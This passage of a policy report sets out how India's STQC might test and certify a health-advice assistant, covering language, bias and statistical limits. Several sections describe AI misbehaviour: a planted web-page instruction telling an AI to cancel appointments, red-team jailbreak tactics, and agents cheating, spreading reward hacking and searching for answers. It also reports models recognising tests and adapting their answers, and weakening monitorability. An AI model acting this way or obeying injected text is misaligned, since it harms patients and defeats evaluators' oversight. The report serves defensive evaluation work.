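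### What the testers can see

The tier also determines how much access STQC needs. Each level in the table lets testers find faults they would probably miss at the level above.

| Access | What testers can do | What they can find |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Send messages as a patient would | Wrong advice, poor Tamil, leaked data, needless refusals |
| Use without safeguards | Turn off the filters and use a version of the model that does not refuse | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
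| Internal records | Read logs, failed tests, complaints and, where the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning | Faults the company already knows about, and the steps that led to a wrong action |
| Model weights | Run, retrain and examine the model themselves | How easily retraining removes refusals, and some hidden behaviour |

If testers with only ordinary user access ask for malicious software and get a refusal, they can't tell whether the model lacks the skill or a filter blocked the request. The difference matters because a criminal may find a way around a filter.

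The Pune company can show STQC its own instructions, filters and logs, but only the American developer can provide a version of the model without safeguards. So far, governments have obtained this kind of access mostly by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no power to demand a model, has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others before release. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given the institute's testers models that do not refuse requests, along with the reasoning of a program that monitors for misuse.

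India has a smaller precedent. Its cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has access to Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos model in an isolated environment, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. But CERT-In is using the model to look for flaws in software, and an agreement for that purpose would not necessarily let officials test the model itself.

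STQC would rarely need the weights to test a health assistant. Holding them would make its laboratory a target for thieves, so testers who did need them could work on the developer's premises. Open-weight models avoid this problem because STQC can download them.

### Seven risks and possible pass marks

Pass marks should be set before the tests begin, or officials will be tempted to fit them to the result. The numbers below are illustrations, and nobody has shown that they are right.

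| Risk | Measure | Grader | Possible pass mark | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | Share of emergencies sent to urgent care, and share of minor complaints sent there needlessly | Two doctors who speak the language, and a third to settle disputes | At least 99% of emergencies, at most 10% of minor complaints | Health ministry |
| Help with cyberattacks | Attack tasks that testers complete with the assistant but not without it | Software that records a break-in, plus security experts | None in 200 hours of attempts | CERT-In and the National Security Council Secretariat |
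| Help with biological weapons | Answers that give a novice a dangerous step that is hard to find elsewhere | Specialists with security clearance | None | Senior ministers, on biologists' advice |
| Privacy leaks | Invented patient records that testers manage to extract | Software that searches replies for the planted details | None in 10,000 attempts | The government, in rules under the data protection law |
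| Bias by caste, religion or gender | Gap in emergency referrals between messages that differ only in the patient's group | Software for the gap, reviewers from the affected groups for tone | At most 1 percentage point | Parliament, after hearing the national commissions for Scheduled Castes, minorities and women |
| Weakness in some languages | Results on the same medical cases in every language, script and mixture | Doctors who are native speakers | The medical pass mark in each version separately | Health ministry |
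| Unintended actions with tools | Runs in which the assistant does something the user did not allow | Software that compares the action log with a list of permissions, and people for unclear cases | No irreversible action, and at most one minor one in 1,000 runs | MeitY, on CERT-In's advice |

STQC is not in the last column because deciding how much harm to accept is not a laboratory's job. The Bureau of Indian Standards has a committee on AI that could standardise the methods. Garg lists MeitY, several of the Indian Institutes of Technology, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services among the committee's active participants. They know a great deal about testing, but some also sell AI systems, which is a good reason for public authorities to set the pass marks.

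### Medical advice in Hindi, Tamil and everything between

The medical test is the most important for this product. Doctors label each case as an emergency, as not urgent, or as too vague to judge, and the laboratory compares the assistant's answers with those labels.

Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test in *Script Gap*, using 3,153 real messages that mothers, pregnant women and carers had sent to an Indian maternal-health service. On average, the four best models recognised only 65% to 68% of emergencies, depending on whether the message was in English, an Indian script or Roman letters. A 99% pass mark would have kept all four off the market, though they date from 2025 or earlier and newer models probably do better.

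People do not always agree on the answers either. When the researchers had 200 of the messages labelled a second time, the labels matched for 87.5% of them. A 99% mark therefore makes sense only for cases the doctors agree on. STQC would have to score the disputed cases separately, since dropping them would make the test easier than real life.

The scoring also has to account for the rest of the conversation. When the messages were in Roman letters, the models called 15.3% of emergencies not urgent and another 19.4% too vague to judge. Calling an emergency not urgent could kill the patient, whereas calling it too vague may do no harm if the assistant asks a sensible question and then sends the patient to hospital. STQC should therefore test whole conversations, with an actor or a second program playing the patient.

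A laboratory that tested only Devanagari would miss most of the assistant's real use. In the maternal-health service's data, 83% of Hindi messages were in Roman script, so a patient with chest pain is more likely to type "seene mein dard" than the same words in Devanagari. Among the better models, the combined score for all three labels averaged one to eight points lower for Roman letters than for Indian scripts, and up to 24 points lower in the worst case, Nepali.

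Real messages in different scripts also differ in content, so it is hard to know what caused the drop. Khullar and colleagues therefore took 453 cases that doctors had already classified and used a model to translate each into both scripts of six languages. The average gap was 5.4 points. STQC could use the same method for its language test, with native speakers checking the translations. It would need to create the Tamil cases itself, because the study did not include Tamil.

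Many Indians also mix English into their sentences. For *Indi-RomCoM*, Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026) turned 700 English test items into 8,400 versions that mix English with Hindi, Tamil, Bengali or Gujarati at three levels of intensity, all in Roman letters. Native bilingual speakers rated how natural a sample of these sounded. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.7% on the English items and 61.2% on the most heavily mixed ones. Sarvam-30B, an Indian model, fell from 64.2% to 56.1%, so building a model in India does not solve the problem. The items were not medical, but STQC could create mixed-language versions of its emergency cases in the same way. It should also count replies that switch back to English, as the researchers did, because a patient who reads only Tamil could not use them.

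Voice messages need their own test because speech-to-text software can transcribe a symptom incorrectly before the model receives it. The laboratory would need recordings with regional accents, mixed languages and street noise.

A company that fails may have a simple fix. When Khullar and colleagues converted messages from Roman to native script before giving them to the model Qwen3-80B, its score rose from 70.5 to 78.0. STQC could publish general findings like this for all applicants, which would be safer than advising one company privately and then judging the result.

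Patients ask about much more than emergencies, and some questions may rest on a false belief, such as which herb to take "since surgery makes cancer spread". A good assistant corrects the belief before it answers. For *Safer in Translation?* (2025), Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues had native speakers translate 500 such cancer questions into five languages of the subcontinent. *CLINIC* (2025) covers 15 languages, including Hindi, and tests whether models refuse needlessly or mishandle misspelled medical terms. STQC could also draw on the ordinary primary-care questions in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025).

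Software can score a three-way choice, but doctors need to assess free-text advice. *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models in Generating Telugu Responses* (Bhanusree, Vissamsetty and colleagues, 2026) used both gynaecologists and an automatic similarity measure to assess chatbots' answers about pregnancy. Relying on the similarity score alone would be dangerous, because "go to hospital" and "don't go to hospital" would score as similar.

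The government has already started building a platform for such tests. IIT Kanpur developed the platform, BODH, with the National Health Authority, and PIB describes it as a structured way to test health AI before deployment at scale. According to Millennium Post, it uses central private test sets, which should make it harder for developers to train their models on the answers. The health minister launched BODH in February 2026, but Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) still described it as under development in May and linked it to the handling of insurance claims.

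Think Global Health reports that India's health AI strategy, SAHI, also proposes national testing before large-scale use. IMPRI's *SAHI and BODH* notes that the strategy is a guiding document, not a law. The Pune company can therefore ignore it unless Parliament makes it binding.

### Caste, religion and gender

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) wrote a standard for measuring whether an AI system is fair. An assessor uses a questionnaire to rate the risk of bias, chooses measures and thresholds, and then tests the system. The Press Information Bureau lists a project by IIIT Delhi and TEC, supported by the IndiaAI Mission, to build a certification process from the same three steps.

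The standard suits a bank's loan software better than a chatbot. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), two of whom work at TEC, write in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* that it focuses on tabular data and on models that learn from labelled examples. They propose extending it to language models, partly by swapping words such as "he" and "she" in a test and checking whether the results change.

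STQC could do the same with patients. It would send the assistant two messages that describe the same chest pain, one signed with a surname common among Dalits and the other with a Brahmin surname. Other pairs would change a Muslim name to a Hindu one, or a man to a woman. An occupation or a neighbourhood can also indicate caste, so the pairs should vary those too. Doctors would have to approve each pair, because some differences in the assistant's answers would be medically justified. For example, heart attacks can cause different symptoms in women and men.

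TEC's standard combines several measures into a single number. They include the difference between groups in how often people get the favourable outcome, and the same difference among only the people who should get it. For each attribute, such as caste, the assessor calculates a Bias Index by squaring these differences, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The assessor then combines the indices for all the attributes in the same way and subtracts the result from 1 to get the Fairness Score, so a perfectly fair system scores 1.

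A system can have a high Fairness Score and still have a serious fault. Suppose the two gaps are 3 and 4 percentage points for caste, 1 and 1 for religion, and 2 and 2 for gender. The Bias Index for caste is about 0.035 and the Fairness Score is about 0.976, but the assistant misses four more emergencies in every hundred among Dalit patients than among others. The one-point limit in the table above applies to each group separately so that a system with this fault would fail.

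Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, turned the standard into a free tool, which is now listed on AIKosh, the government's portal for AI resources. They tried it on American criminal records, with one model meant to be fair and two meant to be biased. Yet the gap in favourable outcomes was larger for the "fair" model (0.187) than for the one with racial bias (0.106). Prakash and colleagues use the "fair" model as the baseline for the Bias Index, whereas Agarwal and colleagues describe a comparison with ideal values. If the baseline is poor, a system could lose points for being fairer. STQC would have to settle on the ideal values before using the score.

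### Attacks, leaks and wrong bookings

Tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons belong mostly in the model file, because one set of results can serve every Indian company that rents the model. For cyberattacks, testers turn off the safeguards, put the model in an isolated network and record whether it can break into other machines. For biology, they can compare how well novices plan a harmless laboratory task with and without the model's help.

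STQC then has to test whether a user could get the same help through the health assistant. Refusing the assistant a certificate would not stop criminals from getting that help if they could use the American developer's own chatbot. The assistant's certificate should therefore depend on its safeguards, and the law would need a separate rule for the model.

To test privacy, STQC plants invented patient records in the assistant's database and tries to extract them while posing as other users. Because the records are fake, a successful attack hurts nobody and software can detect the leak with certainty.

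Testing the booking tool requires a simulated clinic. Testers might hide an instruction in the clinic's web page telling any AI system that reads it to cancel the day's other appointments. They then compare everything the tool did with what the user allowed. A tool that booked the right slot but opened another patient's file would fail, even though the user would not have noticed.

Test messages should look like ordinary traffic, since a model may behave differently if it detects a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) studies this in Hindi, Tamil and other Indian languages.

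### Red-teaming and the company's own evidence

After the fixed tests, a red team gets a few weeks to try to break the assistant in any way it can. The team for this product might include a Tamil-speaking nurse, a security expert and a teenager who texts in a mixture of Hindi and English. They might argue with the assistant for fifty messages until it agrees that an overdose is safe, or split a dangerous question between two languages. One serious finding can block the certificate even if all the average scores are good.

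Software can try thousands of variations while people follow up the promising ones. The IndiaAI Mission is funding a tool for this called Anvil, from IIIT Dharwad and the company Globals ITES. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that Anvil was one of five projects chosen from more than 400 proposals. It is meant for penetration testing and evaluation of language models. The announcement gives no details of its methods, so it is too early to tell whether it would help with Tamil or with booking tools.

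STQC could also use free foreign software. The UK institute publishes Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation offers Project Moonshot, which combines standard tests with red-teaming. In late 2024, Singapore also organised an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries, including India, tested models for cultural bias in English and in their own languages. An Indian version could recruit people in Madurai or Patna who know which local insults and home remedies to test the system with.

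The company will already have tested its system, and ignoring the results would be wasteful. Singapore's original AI Verify toolkit shows how to organise such evidence. A company uses it to run technical tests on its own system and to answer questions about its procedures under eleven principles, such as fairness and human oversight. The toolkit then produces a report, but it sets no pass mark and relies on the company to assess itself.

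An Indian certifier would have to check that evidence. STQC could repeat a random tenth of the company's tests on the fixed version and add new questions of the same kind. If the assistant did well on the old questions and badly on the new ones, the company had probably adjusted it to fit its own test. STQC would also check which version the company had tested, who had graded the answers and whether the file left out any failures that appear in the logs.

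Patients could help judge what counts as a failure. A patients' group might object to an answer that a doctor might accept, such as one that tells a woman to bring her husband to the clinic. CivicDataLab's *ParakhAI* is a government-backed project to build a framework for auditing high-risk systems with public participation.

### The safety case

The process described so far works like a long checklist. A safety case instead requires the company to show, through a structured argument backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the early 1990s, following a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

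The Pune company would begin with one main claim, such as that adults in India who use the assistant in Hindi or Tamil are no less likely to get urgent care in time than if they had not used it. It would then break this down into smaller claims:

- The assistant recognises emergencies in every script and mixture that its users write.
- It refers people to a human helpline when it does not understand them.
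- The booking tool never offers a later appointment to someone who needs an ambulance.
- The company notices a drop in quality within a day and can reverse the change that caused it.

Each claim needs evidence and a list of assumptions. Reviewers looking for gaps might notice that all the evidence for the helpline claim comes from text messages, although the assistant also accepts voice. A checklist written before the assistant accepted voice messages might not mention them, so the company could tick every box without providing evidence about them. The safety case can also cover things that no score measures, such as whether villagers can reach the helpline at night.

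Developers of frontier models can argue in the same way. In 2024, researchers from the UK institute and elsewhere published a template for arguing that a model cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. As models get better at hacking, that argument stops working for the strongest ones, so their developers have to show that their safeguards would hold, which is harder.

A safety case can also become an exercise in persuasion. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found its safety case was full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A well-written argument from the Pune company could mislead an inexperienced examiner in the same way. The company would find it harder to explain away a score of 93% on a test with a 99% pass mark.

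The two methods work best together. STQC could set fixed pass marks for whatever it can measure. For the rest, it could require a safety case, but only from companies in the top tier. It should also pay someone to argue against each case.

### The decision

ISO's standard for product certifiers bars the people who evaluate a product from deciding whether to certify it. A separate panel at STQC would therefore make that decision after reading the test reports, the red team's findings and the safety case.

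Suppose the assistant passes every test in Hindi and in Tamil script, but recognises only 96% of emergencies in Roman Tamil. The panel could grant a certificate on condition that the assistant detects Roman Tamil and sends those messages to a nurse until the company fixes the fault and the assistant passes a new test. This would be better than refusing the whole application, which would also deny the assistant to Hindi speakers, or leaving Roman Tamil out of the certificate, because users would type it anyway.

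The certificate would name the company, the versions of the model and the instructions, the languages, the tools and the conditions. STQC would publish it with a summary of the scores for each language and group, the serious faults testers found and what the company did about them. It would keep secret anything that might help someone make a weapon, as well as the test questions, so that it could use similar questions again.

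A company that disagrees could first ask for a new panel and then go to a tribunal. India already has a suitable one, the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal, which hears appeals under the Information Technology Act. The tribunal would need independent experts, or it would tend to accept whatever STQC told it. Patients' groups should also be able to appeal against an approval, since a company is unlikely to complain that its own test was too easy.

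### After the certificate

If every change needed a new certificate, the company would put off useful repairs. STQC could instead agree on a change plan with the company in advance.

A new clinic address would need only an entry in the log. If the company rewrote the assistant's instructions, it would run a fixed set of automated tests for emergencies, privacy and bias, send STQC the results, and release the update if the assistant still met every pass mark. If the company changed the model or added a language or tool, the assistant would go back to STQC, which would repeat the tests that the change could affect. For a new model, that is nearly all of them. Small changes can add up, so STQC should also run all the tests once a year on the version patients are using.

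The rented model is harder to control, so the model file should commit the American developer to give warning before it changes or retires the model. The Pune company could also send the model the same few hundred questions every night and look for changes in the answers. Some change is normal, so the company would first need to measure the usual variation. Khullar and colleagues found that a model could give a different verdict on the same message when they varied the setting that controls randomness, and that this happened more often with Roman letters.

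Incident reports would cover medical harm as well as security. The company might have 24 hours to report a death or serious injury that could be connected with the assistant's advice, and a month to report near misses. Hospitals should report too, because a patient who waited too long at home is more likely to go to an emergency ward than to write to the company. STQC could also occasionally pose as a patient and compare the assistant's answers with those it gave in the laboratory.

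If something goes wrong, STQC should be able to suspend part of the service, for example by ordering the company to turn off bookings or support for Tamil and leave the rest running. A senior official could suspend the whole assistant immediately for up to 14 days, after which the panel would have to hear the company and confirm or lift the order. Grounds for suspension would include a serious incident, a failed retest, an unreported change and a refusal to give access. Users would need a message with the emergency number, 112, because some would be in the middle of asking about chest pain.

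If the fault lies in the American model, STQC could use the model file to find the other certified products that rely on that model and warn all their makers the same day. Suspending all of these products could leave many people without a service they depend on, so STQC would first have to work out which ones the fault made dangerous.

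## How much a passed test proves

Even a perfect score on the tests described above would leave considerable uncertainty about a system's safety. Suppose the Pune company's health-advice assistant gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 test conversations. If it later handles 10 million conversations a day, it could give 10,000 dangerous answers a day and still be consistent with that result.

### The rule of three

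Let p be the chance that the assistant gives a dangerous answer in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the chance of n in a row without a dangerous answer is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take the largest p for which this chance is at least 5% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

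With 3,000 clean trials, the upper bound is 1 in 1,000, which gives the figure of 10,000 dangerous answers. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the test can't establish that. To show that the rate is below one in a million, STQC would need about 3 million clean trials. Software can grade that many, but if two doctors each had to spend a minute reading every answer, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

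The bound is looser for any one group of users. If STQC spreads 3,000 conversations evenly over six combinations of language and script, only 500 are in Roman Tamil, and finding no failures among them is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 in 170. A single failure raises the bound by more than half, from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

When a pass mark allows some failures, the result depends partly on luck. Suppose an assistant must recognise at least 990 of 1,000 emergencies to pass, but misses 1.5% on average. It will pass about 12% of the time. If the company can retake the test with fresh cases, it has a nearly even chance of passing at least once in five attempts without improving the product. STQC should therefore combine the results of all attempts on the same version.

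Small samples affect real comparisons too. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.0% and 62.8%, respectively.

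Five repeats of 25 scenarios make 125 runs, so a rate of 0.8% is about one cheat. By the arithmetic above, one failure in 125 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The test clearly separates the best models from the worst, but a ministry that set a pass mark of 5% could not be confident whether Opus 5.5's true rate was above or below it.

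### Why real use is not a random sample

The rule of three assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of the ones the assistant will have after release. No laboratory can draw that sample yet, because those conversations have not happened. Suppose 1% of them are of a kind the testers never thought of, such as a parent describing a child's symptoms as her own, and the assistant gets half of those wrong. At 10 million conversations a day, it would give 50,000 bad answers daily, however many tests it had passed on other kinds of conversation.

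The trials may also be less independent than they look. A laboratory could make 3,000 messages by rewording 100 medical cases 30 times each. If the assistant gets either every version of a case right or every version wrong, the laboratory has in effect run only 100 trials, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%.

An AI agent may behave differently alongside other agents than it does when tested alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A booking agent that rarely cheated when a laboratory tested it alone could therefore cheat much more often in a clinic that ran it alongside other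 agents.

Attackers are the furthest from a random sample, since they look for failures and reuse the ones they find. Gray Swan counts 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people who tried to break 26 models in public red-teaming. Only 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded, so the failure rate depends heavily on who is trying. In the company's November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the model that was hardest to break. Even at that rate, 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and a skilled attacker would probably need far fewer.

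The time experts need to break a model's safeguards is a better measure of its resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has timed how long its red team takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, that time rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, although the institute could still bypass every system it tested. A certificate could truthfully report those hours, but not a probability that the safeguards will hold, because thousands of attackers can spend more time on the product in one evening than the red team spent in a month.

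### Abilities that testers miss

A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may lack the skill, or the testers may have given up too early. AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, shows how easily a laboratory could confuse the two. It simulates a company network with strong security controls. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) also reports.

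GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful attempt to hack a network on its own took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A laboratory that stopped every run after five hours would have recorded 12 failures in 12 attempts and might have certified that the model lacked this ability.

Too few attempts can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an earlier and easier AISI simulation, a 32-step attack on a company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. At that rate, a laboratory that made only three attempts would have roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing no success. AISI plots the number of steps each model completes against the amount of text it processes, up to 100 million tokens (word fragments). If the curve is still rising when the token budget runs out, the test has not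 reached the model's limit.

A test can also exaggerate a danger. For Zero Energy, AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security staff were defending the network. A setup error also gave the models a head start. Thesis9 is right that the result does not show that anyone could use the public version to break into a real company. A ministry that ignored those conditions might refuse to certify a product whose safeguards worked well.

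Tests also become outdated quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts spent five months building Zero Energy, and AISI expected it to remain unsolved for some time, but the models solved it on the first try. Once every new model passes a hacking test, testers can no longer use it to distinguish strong hacking ability from extremely strong ability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. An Indian standard that took two years to write could be useless for the strongest models by the time it was published.

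### Leaked questions and unreliable graders

Once test questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, through cheating or because the developer collected most of the web. A high score may then show only that the model remembers the answers. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason. STQC would find that harder, because it would have to send its questions to the American developer's servers to test the Pune company's assistant. The developer could promise not to keep them, but STQC should still write new questions for each round.

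A model with internet access can also look for the answers during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, gave 22 frontier models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Some had searched for published solutions. The strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. If STQC looked only at final scores, it could mistake answers a product had looked up for skill.

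Grading errors distort the results further. Suppose a program grades 1,000 answers, of which 10 are dangerous. If it catches 80% of the dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it will report about 18 failures, of which about 10 are false alarms. The assistant would then fail a test with a 99% pass mark, even though 99% of its answers were safe.

Missed failures matter more when the program reports none. If the grader catches 80% of dangerous answers, 3,000 trials with no reported failures leave room for a failure rate of up to 1 in 800, compared with 1 in 1,000 for a perfect grader. STQC can estimate the catch rate by mixing in answers that doctors have already marked as dangerous. AISI similarly checked its cheating-detection software against examples that people had found by hand, and it still describes its counts as lower bounds. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested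 for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AISI study found cheating by all five of the frontier models it covered.

### Models that recognise a test

More trials do not help if the model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Three million clean conversations in the laboratory would then be poor evidence of how it behaves with patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its newer models can often detect tests and may give the answers that evaluators expect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

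A health assistant may be more careful with a textbook description of a heart attack than with three misspelled words from a patient, even if it isn't scheming. Realistic test messages reduce the problem. STQC could also compare the assistant's laboratory answers with a sample of its answers to real patients, with their consent, and treat a large difference as a reason to reopen the case.

The problem is more serious for the most capable models, as outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show. Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined that part of the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only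 from the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". A certificate based on the same evidence would lose its main support as soon as the developer released a more capable model.

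METR's other reviews of Anthropic this year also found gaps between the evidence and the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR had far more access to internal data. It agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An Indian ministry would probably start with less access than METR had in November.

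Testers have relied partly on watching what a model does and reading its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. STQC should therefore accept a safety case that depends on monitoring only if the company shows that the monitoring works on the current model.

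### Products that change after the test

A certificate describes the version that the laboratory tested, but developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. A certificate issued to "Claude Mythos Preview", for example, would have covered two versions. The earlier one completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then tested the newer one, which succeeded in 6 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had managed.

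Safeguards can also stop working without anybody noticing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that lasted eleven months. If the Pune company's emergency filter failed in the same way, its certificate would look the same, and only checks on the live service, such as the nightly questions, would reveal the failure.

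### What a certificate can still do

Supporters of certification can accept all of this and still argue that a certificate can be useful without proving safety. Tests are much better at exposing a bad product than at proving that a good one is safe. If an assistant misses one emergency in 20, a test with 100 emergencies has a 99% chance of catching at least one miss. The best models in Khullar and colleagues' study recognised only about two thirds of emergencies in real messages. A product that weak would have about a 1% chance of recognising all of the first 12 emergencies in a test, so STQC could reject it in an afternoon.

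A required test also holds a careful company's cheaper rivals to a minimum standard. It creates a record, so if a patient dies, investigators can rerun the old cases to see whether the product has become worse since the test or was always weak on that kind of question. Developers can also fix the problems testers find. The UK government says AI companies have used AISI's findings to strengthen their safeguards.

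This reply is convincing for common, easily recognised faults, which include most of the ways a health assistant could hurt someone. It is much weaker for rare catastrophes. If one successful request for help with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people, a bound of one in a million is not reassuring, and no laboratory can run enough trials to establish a much lower one. Screening would still catch models with no working safeguards, but the ministry could not honestly promise more than that.

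Some risks may not yet be measurable well enough to certify. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. A ministry could still require developers to publish their evidence about that risk, but it should leave the risk off the certificate, because a tick for it would look as reliable as the tick for emergency referrals.

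A limited release could supply some of the evidence that laboratories can't. If MeitY first allowed the assistant to serve 1% of its expected users, it would have 100,000 conversations a day, or 3 million in a month. These would be real messages, so the sampling problem would shrink, but patients would bear the risk. The conversations would also provide this evidence only if somebody checked them instead of waiting for complaints.

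### Wording that claims no more than the tests show

Some evaluators and developers already limit their claims in useful ways. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) begins by stating the exact dates it covers and whether missing information affected its conclusions. When OpenAI had preliminary results on an upcoming model's hacking ability, it wrote that it "cannot rule out" the highest level in its framework, which is more informative than a pass or fail.

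An Indian certificate could follow the same habits by naming the exact version, giving counts, describing the testers' effort and listing what they did not test. For the Pune company's assistant, with invented results, it might read:

> STQC tested version 4.2 of this assistant, running on the model version named below, from 1 to 26 February 2027. The tests covered text and voice messages from adults in Hindi and Tamil. Doctors prepared 3,000 emergency cases, and the assistant sent the patient to urgent care in all but 20. If real messages resemble these cases, the assistant probably misses no more than 1 emergency in 100, but it may miss more if they differ. Testers made 10,000 attempts to extract other patients' records, and none succeeded. A red team of six people spent three weeks trying to obtain dangerous advice and succeeded twice. The company fixed both faults and the same attacks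 then failed, but other attacks may work. STQC did not test advice about children, other languages, or use alongside other AI agents. It could not examine the underlying model's weights, and it cannot rule out that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. This certificate covers only the version named here, expires on 28 February 2028, and does not establish that the assistant is safe.

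The figure of 1 in 100 comes from the same kind of calculation as the rule of three. Twenty misses in 3,000 is an observed miss rate of 0.7%, with a 95% upper bound of just under 1%. A certificate that gave only the 0.7% would leave out the uncertainty, and one that said "99% accurate" would also leave out the kind of case it applied to.

Hospitals and journalists might read the full text, but few patients would. The assistant could show patients a shorter version: "This assistant was tested on emergencies in Hindi and Tamil, but it can still miss one. If you think this is an emergency, call 112 now."

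## Staff, computing power and delay

The hypothetical certificate for the Pune company's assistant depends on 3,000 emergency cases, 10,000 attempts to extract records and three weeks of red-teaming. STQC would need staff, computers and the cooperation of an American developer to do this work, and it would need them again for every applicant. Its experience with security cameras suggests that the wait for testing could be a bigger problem than the testing itself.

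### What a testing body needs

Most of the staff would be evaluation engineers. They build the simulated clinic, write the programs that run thousands of test conversations, and work out whether a surprising score comes from the product or from a bug in the test. AI companies want the same people and pay far more than a ministry.

Cybersecurity testers must be able to break into a network themselves, or they can't judge how impressive a model's attack is. Biologists need security clearance as well as laboratory experience. For the language tests, STQC needs linguists, and doctors who speak Hindi, Tamil and the mixtures of languages that patients type. It could hire most of the doctors by the hour.

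The computing systems must be secure as well as powerful. Hacking tests need a network with no route to the internet, and questions about pathogens need machines that few people can access. Saving money on computing also makes the results less reliable. The UK's AISI warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheaper ones may understate what a model can do, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

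Staff and computing power are of little use for testing closed models without an agreement with the developer. The agreement would have to specify how long before release the testers get the model, whether they get a version without safeguards, who sees the results, and what the developer may do with the test questions.

### Four public testing bodies

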